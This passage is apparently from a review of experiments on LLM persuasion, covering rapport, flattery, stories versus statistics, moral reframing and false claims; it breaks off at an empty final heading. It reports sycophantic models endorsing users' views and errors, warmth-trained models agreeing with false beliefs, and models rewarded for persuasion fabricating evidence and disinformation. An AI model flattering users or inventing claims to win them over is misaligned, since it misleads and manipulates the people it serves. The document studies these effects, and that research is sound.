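The listening LLM also made few factual claims. At the estimated 0.30 points per claim, it should have trailed the LLM with the information instruction by 5.8 points in study 3, and the actual gap was 6.3. The close match is not very surprising, since the estimate came partly from these same conversations. But the listening LLM also did 3.5 points worse than the LLM with the plain instruction, which made only about two more claims per conversation. That difference in claims predicts a gap of just 0.6 points, so the late start to the argument probably reduced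 persuasion more than the missing facts did.

This is not a fair test of rapport. On the doorstep, canvassers added listening and stories to their usual arguments and spent six extra minutes on them, whereas in the chat, listening took time away from the arguments. An LLM also has no experiences of its own to share, so it must either leave out its side of the exchange or make something up. The topics also differ. A voter who is hostile to immigrants may have to think less of himself to change his mind, which few people would have to do over the speed limit in their street.

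A better test would give two LLMs the same arguments and have one spend extra time listening. The video experiment, which used human persuaders, comes closest to that, and listening didn't help there either. Similarly, in the conspiracy experiments, an AI that showed much less rapport than the standard version was no less persuasive. But none of these experiments rules out a small benefit.

### Agreement makes people surer of what they already think

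An AI can flatter people by agreeing with them, or it can praise them while arguing against their position. Most experiments on sycophancy test agreement.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants had short conversations about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with either a sycophantic chatbot, instructed to validate their views, or a disagreeable one that questioned them. A control group talked about cats and dogs instead. People became more extreme and more certain in their opinions after talking to the sycophantic chatbot, and less extreme and less certain after talking to the disagreeable one.

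A more extreme opinion is one further from the middle of the scale, in either direction. Suppose two people rate the 20-mile-an-hour limit at 70 and 30, and each talks to an AI that agrees with them. If they finish at 75 and 25, both have become more extreme, but their average is still 50, so a campaign for the limit would have gained nothing. The campaign's AI would have to disagree with the person at 30 at some point to win him over.

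Agreement can still help a persuader when the other person already leans toward the persuader's view. If someone is 60% decided, an AI that tells her she is right may stop her from looking for objections, strengthening her existing view rather than changing it.

Even the strengthening seems to depend mostly on information. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a third experiment in which some of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots supplied facts, while others only validated people or disagreed with them. Rathje and colleagues found that the one-sided facts mainly drove the changes in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

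Participants also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, perhaps because people notice a slant only when it goes against them. An AI that argues against someone's view therefore starts at a disadvantage, however good its evidence is.

### Advice about personal conflicts

Agreement from AI models has also affected how people judge their own behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done, and found that they did so 49% more often than people did. One test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of the cases where the forum had decided the poster was in the wrong.

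The preprint by Cheng and colleagues describes two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply in which an AI told them they were either in the right or in the wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. The table shows how ratings differed between people with a sycophantic AI and people with a critical one, on scales of about seven points.

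| Rating | Imagined dispute (95% interval) | Real conflict (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Quality of the AI's replies | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
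| Trust in the AI's morals | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

According to The Decoder, 75% of people who talked to a critical AI apologised or admitted fault in their letters to the other person in the dispute, compared with 50% of those who talked to a sycophantic one.

A difference of one point on a seven-point scale is large for a single conversation, but it isn't the effect of flattery alone. In the experiment on real conflicts, the critical AI had instructions to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Neither this experiment nor the other one had a neutral group, so the figures compare two AIs pushing people in opposite directions, much as the election experiments did. If both AIs were equally influential, each moved people by about half a point.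 But the sycophantic AI may have done very little while the critical one shook people's confidence, which would make this evidence that disagreement persuades.

The replies differed in content as well as attitude. The sycophantic AI was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's perspective. People who felt justified afterward may have been responding to the praise, or they may not have heard the other side.

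A friendly tone doesn't explain the result. In the imagined disputes, the team wrote each reply in both a machine-like style and the style of a close friend, and the style made no difference to whether people thought they were in the right. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior* describes a further test that labeled the advice as coming from either a human or a machine. Participants trusted the advice more when it was labeled as human, but the validating advice influenced them equally under either label.

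### Praise from an AI that disagrees

A persuader can also compliment someone and then argue against them. In an experiment reported in *AI-Supported Information Seeking (2026)*, participants used an AI to learn about ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The experiment separately varied the slant of the AI's information (for or against the system) and its tone (neutral or highly sycophantic). The slant strongly affected participants' attitudes, and the tone had a smaller, independent effect.

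This is some evidence that flattery can influence opinions on an unfamiliar policy. An independent effect of tone doesn't show that flattery made the slanted information more persuasive, because that would require the sycophantic tone to widen the gap between people who saw favourable information and those who saw unfavourable information. Both the slant and the tone had less effect on people who had come across ranked-choice voting before.

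*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports the result most favourable to flattery. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with an adviser who argued for a particular answer. An LLM coded 3,563 of these conversations for 14 features, including flattery, mathematical arguments and appeals to authority. The team then checked which features correlated with successful persuasion when an LLM adviser disagreed with the participant.

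Flattery had the strongest association:

- Taken by itself, it went with 1.55 times the odds of success.
- After adjustment for the other tactics, the figure was 1.83.
- When the team looked only at the adviser's first message, it was 2.49.

If advisers who don't flatter succeeded half the time, multiplying their odds by 2.49 would raise their success rate to about 71%.

These are correlations, because the team did not assign flattery at random. An adviser may praise someone because they are already starting to agree ("exactly, you've got it"), so that persuasion causes the flattery. Looking only at the first message reduces this problem, and the team also adjusted for the length of the participant's opening message and for whether it contained a question, a challenge or open disagreement. But other differences remain. Someone who writes politely or admits to being unsure may attract more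 praise and also be easier to persuade. The questions also had right answers, and people may accept correction more readily on a physics puzzle than on abortion.

In the same data, the odds of success were only 0.39 times as high when the adviser acknowledged the other person's reasoning, for instance by writing that it could see why they would think that. Advisers did this more often when facing disagreement and when arguing for a wrong answer, both of which make persuasion harder, so the figure doesn't show that acknowledging people's views puts them off. The association disappeared in the analysis that included the other tactics.

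Flattery isn't essential to persuasion. GPT-5 flattered people 8% of the time, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5 in similar conversations, yet GPT-5 still persuaded people more often than human advisers did.

The flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues is more informative about cause and effect because it randomized whether the assistant was warm. When the assistant didn't refer to people's backgrounds, adding praise and emojis made it about 7 points less persuasive. The added warmth did not detectably change how much people trusted the assistant.

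Praise may have made the assistant seem less competent, or made its aim to persuade more obvious, but neither explanation has much direct support. Once the team adjusted for the length and readability of the answers, the drop was no longer distinguishable from chance. The warm assistant was also compared with one that people already found fairly warm, at 4.5 on a seven-point scale. And stock praise such as "great question" doesn't show that the speaker has understood something, as a good compliment can. The safest conclusion is that stock praise doesn't help a persuader much, but nobody has properly tested compliments that show understanding.

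### Models trained to be warm

Companies increasingly train their models to be warm, which can change the content of their replies as well as the tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote replies from real conversations in a warmer style, while trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models on the result. They then asked the original and warm versions questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

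The warm versions gave wrong answers more often, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The gap grew to 11 points when the user included a mistaken belief with the question, and to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. For example, a warm model might comfort a sad user who thinks the Earth is flat and then agree that it is.

The warm models did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model, which did worse on general knowledge, so they had not simply become less capable. When the team trained three of the models on cold, direct replies instead, their error rates stayed about the same or fell. This suggests that the warmth itself probably caused the extra errors, perhaps because models learn from what people write, and people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other.

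This kind of warmth could make an AI less persuasive, because an AI cannot talk someone out of a conspiracy theory if it gives in when they object. Jones and colleagues found that LLM advisers who disagreed with a participant succeeded in 71% of conversations when they held to their position and in only 8% when they conceded. Some of the participants they conceded to may have been impossible to persuade anyway, but conceding probably didn't help.

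Ibrahim and colleagues studied models, not their users, so they did not test whether warmth makes people *accept* errors. The experiments on people give little sign that it does. In the flood-barrier experiment, warmth had no detectable effect on how many people followed the assistant's advice, and a friendly style made no difference to people's judgments in the imagined disputes. But neither experiment gave people factual errors to catch.

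Warm models could mislead people more even if people don't trust them more, because they may make more errors. Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time and people accept half of its wrong answers, which is 10 false answers per 100 questions. If warmth training raised the error rate to 27.4% and people still accepted half of the wrong answers, they would accept almost 14.

### Rapport over weeks and months

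Rapport between people usually takes longer than ten minutes to develop, so experiments with a single conversation may miss most of its effect. Jones and colleagues point out that studies of AI persuasion generally use an unfamiliar, anonymous AI, whereas people in everyday life return to the same assistant repeatedly. If trust grows with use, short experiments underestimate how persuasive such an assistant could be, but they overestimate it if people learn when not to believe the assistant.

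The best evidence that flattery matters in the long run comes from the experiment on real conflicts, where people rated their likelihood of using the AI again 13% higher after a sycophantic conversation than after a critical one. An AI that people enjoy talking to gets more chances to persuade them, even if being pleasant doesn't make any single argument more convincing. It may also learn more about them. However, the experiment didn't track whether participants actually returned.

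The effect of repeated agreement might also build up. The United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model in which a person shares a hunch and the AI agrees. The person treats that agreement as evidence, becomes more confident and tries out a bolder version. The AI agrees again, and the cycle continues until the person is almost certain of something false.

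A simplified version shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a user believes that an AI is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one. By the rules of probability, each agreement should then double the odds that the idea is true:

odds after *n* agreements = starting odds × 2ⁿ.

If each agreement from an AI doubled the odds a user gave to an idea, a user who started out 10% confident would be 78% confident after five agreements and over 99% after ten. A user who started at 1% would still reach 91% after ten. But a sycophantic AI agrees whether or not the idea is true, so a user who fully understood this would keep their starting confidence. Real users presumably fall somewhere in between, and they may also tire of repeated praise or hear from friends who disagree. *Alignment Without Understanding (2025)* argues that long exposure to sycophantic AI could make people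 overconfident and weaken their critical thinking, but it doesn't measure either effect.

In Google DeepMind's five-day study, personalisation didn't make people feel any closer to the AI. Closeness may be hard to create, or five days may be too short for it to develop.

In the listening experiment, canvassers who listened made a better impression but didn't change more minds in that conversation than those who didn't, and the experiment didn't include a second one. A good impression might help persuade people later, when the same person asks for a favour or makes a claim that is hard to check. To test this, researchers could have people talk to either a warm or a neutral AI for several months, and then have both AIs make the same argument.

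## Do stories, emotion and moral appeals work better than statistics?

In the video experiment by Santoro and colleagues, canvassers changed minds by telling a story, whether or not they listened well. The experiment didn't compare the story with statistics about immigration, so it doesn't show which works better. Many other studies have compared stories with statistics in messages written by people, and on average the two are about equally persuasive.

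In a typical experiment, everyone reads a message with the same conclusion, but half see it supported by one person's experience and half by numbers. A leaflet for the 20-mile-an-hour limit might describe a girl hit by a car outside her school, or give the number of children hit each year. In 1997, Mike Allen and Raymond Preiss combined 15 such comparisons and found a small advantage for statistics. With more data, the advantage disappeared. Across 65 comparisons with 13,113 participants, the difference was a correlation of 0.016 (interval −0.014 to 0.045), where 0 means no difference.

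An average difference near zero can result from opposite effects that cancel out. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), a meta-analysis that separated the outcomes, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that stories increased people's sense of risk and their intention to act. Statistics affected attitudes only under some conditions, and more when the figures were local. The large experiments with LLMs mostly measured beliefs and opinions, the outcomes on which statistics tend to do better than stories.

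The audience matters too. Anecdotes tend to persuade people more than statistics do when an issue involves a severe threat or their own health, but less when they have less at stake emotionally. Ng, See and Cheung (2025), in *The Influence of affective and cognitive appeals on persuasion outcomes*, combined 133 samples from 22 countries and found that emotional appeals were relatively more persuasive in collectivist cultures. Most LLM experiments so far have taken place in Britain and North America, which are individualist by the usual measures.

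### Why a story might get past objections

The main psychological explanation for why stories persuade is transportation, a state in which people's attention moves from the real world into the story. *Does the Story Matter?* (2025), a study of an educational game about misinformation, summarises the theory. People who are absorbed in a story, or who identify with a character, should argue back less, feel less pressured and be less inclined to avoid a message that contradicts their views. Some theorists hold that people cannot be transported and argue back at the same time.

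If that is right, stories should help most with people who would reject an open argument. A driver who regards speed limits as harassment has answers ready for casualty figures. He may still follow a story about another driver who hit a child and thinks about it every day, and so consider the limit from a point of view he would never have taken in a debate. He may also miss a weak step in the story's reasoning.

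*Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) tested whether emotional framing makes people worse at detecting fallacies. LLMs made arguments more emotional by changing the wording or adding a little imagery or storytelling. These changes added only about 12 to 17 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, depending on the model, but people became worse at detecting fallacies in the arguments. Raters found imagery the most emotional of the techniques, though they agreed only weakly with one another, with an average correlation of 0.20. People can miss a fallacy without accepting the argument's conclusion, so this finding doesn't directly show that emotional framing is more persuasive.

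Stories can also change how people see their opponents without changing what they think of a policy. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), participants read AI-written stories based on feedback from a community. They felt more respect and trust towards people with different perspectives when the stories mostly described experiences than when they mostly gave opinions. Several participants were upset to learn that an AI had written the stories, which could be a problem for an LLM that relies on personal stories.

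### Making the reader the main character

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives. It asks about a person's circumstances, writes an opening scene to fit them, and suggests short continuations while the person writes for six or seven minutes. The person can accept or ignore each suggestion.

In the first experiment (1,007 people), participants faced a 14-month wait, in a story, to see a specialist because of cuts to grants for specialist training. In the second (894 people), the story had a cyberattack on satellites disrupt their day. One comparison group read a ready-made story on the same broad issue, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows the system's effects in standard deviations.

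| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy | Ready-made story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The risk felt closer in both experiments, but opinions changed much more on satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people already had more settled views on science funding because it had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites over the previous two years. Consistent with this, the personal story raised support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the ready-made one among participants who said they knew little about science funding, but had almost no effect among the rest.

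Absorption in the story, which researchers call transportation, explained little of this effect. In a mediation analysis, the personal stories changed attitudes mainly by making the issue seem relevant to people's own lives. They did not absorb people more than that relevance would predict. The team measured perceived relevance, absorption and attitudes at the same time, so the analysis can't establish which caused which.

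The participants' comments suggest another explanation, that they had learned something. Many said they had discovered how much of their day depended on satellites, including card payments. A short, plain list of services that would fail might have taught them the same thing, but no group in the experiments was given one. The experiments therefore compared one kind of story with another and did not test whether stories work better than facts.

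Specific details can make a story more persuasive or less. The 14-month wait was the second most common reason people gave both for the story working and for it failing. Some found the wait implausible, and others accepted it but doubted that funding cuts would cause it. Someone who knows how long specialists' waiting lists are would be well placed to raise either objection. The system could also get a personal detail badly wrong, as when it suggested calling an aunt who had died.

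### Arguing from the listener's own values

Moral reframing draws on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. According to the theory, American liberals mostly emphasise care and fairness, while conservatives give the other three more weight than liberals do. Activists tend to argue from their own values, which may be why they often fail to convince the other side.

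Environmental protection is the classic example. The usual argument appeals to care by saying that pollution harms people and wildlife. In a 2013 paper, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer instead tried a message that appealed to purity, describing how contaminated the environment had become and the need to cleanse it. This message largely eliminated the difference between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes. Feinberg and Willer later had some success arguing for same-sex marriage to conservatives in terms of loyalty, and for military spending to liberals in terms of fairness.

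Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022) collected 702 experiments that matched messages to people's goals, needs or values, but they say understanding of how and when to use this technique is limited.

A person's top value is hard to guess from their politics. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *Red, blue, and morally alike*, asked 3,455 people about their values and found that care and compassion was the top value for most liberals and most conservatives. Climate messages that matched a person's actual top value modestly increased concern and support for climate policies, but messages based on a wrong guess backfired among moderates and conservatives. An LLM that sends every conservative an argument about purity would therefore often guess wrong, and it would do better to ask people what they value first.

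In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,877 Americans either to a conversation of about six exchanges in which GPT-4o argued for transgender rights, or to no conversation. They told GPT-4o to argue from each person's main moral value, based on answers to a questionnaire, so it might stress fairness to one person and respect for authority to another. Support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the question.

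Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge that any decent argument might have achieved that, because no group talked to an LLM that ignored their values. They found that conversations whose moral content was closer to the participant's values tended to have larger effects, but they did not randomise how close the match was. More people dropped out of the treatment group than the control group (12.2% against 1.5%), although the results held up under several statistical corrections.

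Experiments that include a comparison message are less encouraging. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write messages using the language and beliefs of a US political party, a technique similar to moral reframing. Among 4,955 participants, these messages were no more persuasive than plain ones. In the large UK experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the moral reframing instruction did worse than the plain instruction, and the storytelling instruction matched the plain one.

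### A contrary result for evidence

In that UK experiment, the instruction to use facts and evidence also appeared to work best. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, copied the instruction word for word and found no overall advantage. Their two experiments, in August and November 2025, tested seven models on 19,145 participants. The LLMs argued about a $15 federal minimum wage or letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents.

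The outcome was whether people ended up on the LLM's side. The table shows the results of the second experiment as percentage-point gains over a control group.

| Model | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

These estimates are imprecise because the effects varied between issues and between sides of the argument. But GPT-5's drop is hard to attribute to chance, because GPT-4.1 also became less persuasive with the information instruction in the first experiment, falling from 17.1 points to 12.7.

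An LLM with the plain instruction was free to use evidence and did so, but it cited fewer sources and appealed more to morality. The comparison is therefore between a conversation dominated by evidence and a mixture, and for GPT-5 the mixture worked better. This doesn't show that feelings work better than facts. When Costello and colleagues banned evidence altogether, GPT-4 turned to stories and feelings and lost most of its effect.

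The choice of issues may also explain part of the disagreement with the UK experiment. Americans have argued about the minimum wage and immigration for decades, so an LLM has fewer new facts to offer than it would on one of several hundred British policies, many of them obscure. The measure matters too, because counting only people who switch sides misses smaller shifts. On the full five-point scale, the information instruction produced slightly larger shifts on both issues in the first experiment (0.55 against 0.49 points, and 0.58 against 0.56).

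Chen and colleagues then looked for styles of argument associated with larger changes of opinion. GPT-5 mini compared batches of conversations and proposed explanations for the differences, which the team condensed into ten strategies. GPT-5.2 then rated 4,790 conversations on each strategy from 1 to 5. Each extra point for sources and numbers was associated with only 0.007 points more opinion change on the five-point scale (interval −0.013 to 0.026), while moral appeals were positively associated with opinion change.

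The strongest positive association with opinion change, 0.379, was for urging people to act, for example by calling their state representative. The strongest negative one, −0.334, was for challenging or rebutting them. An LLM is likely to suggest a phone call once someone has changed their mind, and to keep rebutting someone who hasn't, so opinion change may cause the choice of strategy as much as the reverse. The same may be true of moral appeals, so their association with opinion change doesn't show that they persuade people.

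### The same facts, told differently

A fair test of stories against statistics would change only how the facts are presented, and few experiments come close to that. The categories also overlap. A father's account of a hospital visit can include the doctor's remark about survival rates at different speeds, and a bare death toll can frighten people. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that scores the persuasive features of a text. The program counts named people and places as evidence, partly because specific examples make a problem seem more serious, but stories also consist largely of names and specific examples.

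Outside the laboratory, claims often combine emotion with appeals to authority. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) analysed 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined. About 65% used an emotional appeal and about 65% appealed to authority, so at least about 30% must have done both.

A story can also be good evidence. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, one user wrote that "be yourself" was totally useless advice. A man changed the user's mind by describing how he used to put on an act on dates, and stopped only after his parents, several friends and finally a date had told him to be himself. One case where the advice helped is enough to refute the claim that it never helps anyone. But a story about one crash, however moving, can't show how many crashes a lower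 speed limit would prevent.

That exchange appears in *ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026), a study of 963,253 comments on the forum. Users mark comments that change their view with a symbol called a delta. The team trained a program to rate how story-like each comment was. Among comments of the same length, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.57 times the odds of earning a delta. About 1.1% of comments earned one, so that increase in odds corresponds to a rate of roughly 1.8%. Comments that made readers curious about missing details did especially well, but clear characters or a sequence of events added little.

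The advantage therefore remains after adjusting for length, but the study did not adjust for factual content. People may tell stories mainly when they have first-hand knowledge of a subject, which would also make their comments more informative. Two earlier analyses of the same forum, one by members of the same team, found little connection between stories and persuasion. All the comments date from 2013 to 2015, long before LLMs could have written them.

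*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to holding both length and facts equal, though it tested decisions rather than opinions. Each of the 320 participants made 20 judgments, either about whether a student had passed a class or about whether someone's income was above a threshold. They all saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extreme style.

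All the explanations used the same facts and were of similar length. "Narrative" here means continuous prose, not a story with characters, but the extreme version was emotional. The team had asked GPT-4o for propaganda and logical fallacies, and it called one woman "a beacon of success and prosperity".

People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. They followed it no more often when the explanation was extreme than when it was neutral, and if anything less often. Accuracy didn't differ detectably between the groups, because the explanations also led people to follow the AI when it was wrong. About 30% of participants who got no explanation or a neutral one did better than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who got a persuasive or extreme one, though that difference could be due to chance.

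Emotional language therefore gave the AI no measurable advantage when the facts and length were about the same. In the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues, adding personal analogies to a fixed set of arguments also did not help a neutral assistant. But participants in the prediction task had the facts in front of them and learned after each judgment whether they had been right, which probably made them harder to impress. They also had no political loyalties at stake, so the task could not show whether transportation gets around such loyalties, as it is supposed to.

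An experiment could settle the question for opinions by giving people who oppose the speed limit one of two messages of equal length. Both would contain the same three figures, but in one a paramedic would mention them while describing a night at work. If the paramedic's version changed more minds, the story rather than the figures would explain the difference.

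## Do false claims persuade as well as true ones?

In the large UK experiment, the models and instructions that persuaded people most also tended to produce the least accurate claims. The inaccurate claims may have helped persuade people, or they may only have been a by-product of making so many claims.

### How accurate the AI was

Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims with a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. It scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the team counted as accurate. The two professional fact-checkers who counted the claims in 198 messages also scored their accuracy, and the average of their scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.84. The correlation would probably be lower for a random sample of messages, because the team chose these to range from very inaccurate to very accurate,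 and raters agree more easily when the cases differ widely.

The overall figure hides large differences. The instruction to use facts and evidence made the most persuasive models less accurate:

| Model | Accurate claims, information instruction | Accurate claims, other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5 in study 2 | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5 in study 3 | 72% | 82% |

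Some newer models were less accurate than older ones. In study 2, the share of claims that were inaccurate was about 13 percentage points higher for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. In the 500 conversations with the most persuasive combination of features, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%. Those conversations also contained about four times as many claims, so a participant in one of them read six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

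### Do the errors cause the persuasion?

LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that the AI's most persuasive arguments tend to be the least accurate. This does not necessarily mean that false arguments persuade better than true ones. The information instruction, for example, called for facts that people were unlikely to know, and a model is presumably more likely to get obscure facts wrong.

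Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in two ways. In one, they instructed the LLM to fabricate. The large version of Llama then made more inaccurate claims than under the ordinary information instruction but was 0.7 points less persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance.

This test is weaker than it sounds because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, or one extra inaccurate claim in every four conversations of ten claims each. Telling this model to invent things didn't make it more persuasive, but the result is little evidence of how well an invented claim persuades a reader.

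The other test covered every set-up, meaning each combination of model, training and instruction. The team estimated how opinion change depended on both the number of inaccurate claims and the total number of claims. Suppose two set-ups each produce 20 claims per conversation, but four are inaccurate in one and eight in the other. If falsehoods were especially persuasive, the second should change opinions more. That pattern did not appear in any of the three studies.

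The later study of expert persuaders, also by Hackenburg and colleagues, suggests that inaccurate claims are not much less persuasive either. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with opinion change. The number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation between conditions, compared with 89% for the number of all claims. If people had ignored the false claims, counting only the accurate ones should have improved the prediction. The gap between those percentages is uncertain because there were only 13 conditions, but both studies suggest that people respond to what an AI presents as fact, even if it is false.

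People also rarely noticed the difference between true and false claims. Participants in the expert study rated how far their partner had "lied or made things up", and this rating barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Participants' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Mistakes by the automated fact-checker would weaken any real correlation, so people may have been slightly better at spotting falsehoods than 0.05 suggests. They were also members of the public taking a paid survey, with little reason to look anything up.

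### Why a model rewarded for persuasion may start inventing

If false claims persuade as well as true ones, training a system only on persuasive success does not favor true claims. The system can also always make up a claim that fits its argument, even when no true claim does.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, watched this happen in small models. They used reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries different replies and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. The setting was a game based on 1,221 real criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913:

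1. One LLM played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence.
2. It sent three messages to another LLM, which played a juror and gave a probability of conviction after each message.
3. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

The fixed list makes fabricated evidence easier to detect than in an open debate, because any other evidence counts as fabricated. In a case about a man killed in Hammersmith during a ghost scare in 1804, a model claimed that nobody had reported seeing a ghost that night, which the evidence did not support.

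Nobody told the prosecutor to fabricate claims, but against a juror who started at a 10% probability of conviction, it made up about one per trial before training and more than six after 100 rounds of training. Over the same period, the smaller of the two main models went from raising the juror's probability by 49 percentage points to raising it by 86. The fabrication also carried over to games the model had not trained on, in which it tried to sell a house or gave advice about nutrition.

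Some of the models' fabrication was closer to confusion than deceit. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their fabricated claims were true facts about the case, the models sometimes said yes, and they did so more often after training. They also made this mistake more often in the middle of the trial than when asked about the claim separately.

After the models were taught to recognise fabrications, they did so almost perfectly but still used about as many dishonest and coercive tactics. Deducting points for each such tactic cut their number by more than half, but training then increased the models' persuasiveness much less. The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced distortion of the facts.

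The juror in these experiments was an LLM, which may have been easier or harder to fool than a person. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) has the same limitation because it trained LLMs to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

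The closest evidence from real people comes from the UK experiment, where a reward model made Llama more persuasive but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. This loss was much smaller than in the courtroom game, perhaps because the reward model could only choose between Llama's drafts and did not change how Llama wrote them. Training Llama to imitate persuasive conversations, which had not detectably improved its persuasion, raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. So training on persuasive material doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate, but rewarding persuasive success can reduce accuracy.

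### Arguing for and against the same conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of true and false cases, from four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it. Those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 were randomly assigned to an LLM that argued either for the theory (promoting) or against it (debunking). An automated check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so promoting usually meant arguing for a falsehood.

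The first three experiments used GPT-4o. The team removed the model's safeguards for the first experiment and used the standard version for the other two. The model could invent evidence in the first two experiments, but in the third it had to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". The team extracted the claims that supported the AI's side, had a web-searching LLM score them from 0 to 100, and counted those scoring below 40 as false.

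| | Safeguards removed | Standard | Truth-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,092 | 814 | 818 |
| Rise in belief after promoting, in points | 13.6 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| Fall in belief after debunking, in points | 12.1 | 12.9 | 11.0 |
| False claims when promoting | 26.5% | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| False claims when debunking | 11.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

When allowed to make things up, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting a conspiracy theory as at debunking it. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the standard model tried to persuade people of the theory in 97% of conversations. The persuasion results compare people's beliefs before and after the conversation, without a control group. This is a minor problem, because beliefs barely changed in the control groups of the earlier conspiracy experiments.

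In the first experiment, participants rated the AI that misled them as less adversarial than the debunking AI, said they learned more from it, and found its arguments stronger. Their trust in AI also rose more after talking to it. One reason may be that people have often heard the official account of an event but not the detailed case against it. Participants had also chosen theories they found partly believable, so the promoting AI was agreeing with a suspicion they already had.

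Debunking produced very large changes more often than promoting did. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points after debunking, compared with 7% after promoting. Costello and colleagues see this as a possible advantage for the truth, but the limits of the scale may explain some of the difference. People started at 55 on average, and those who started above 60 could not rise by 40 points.

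### What the truth-only instruction changed

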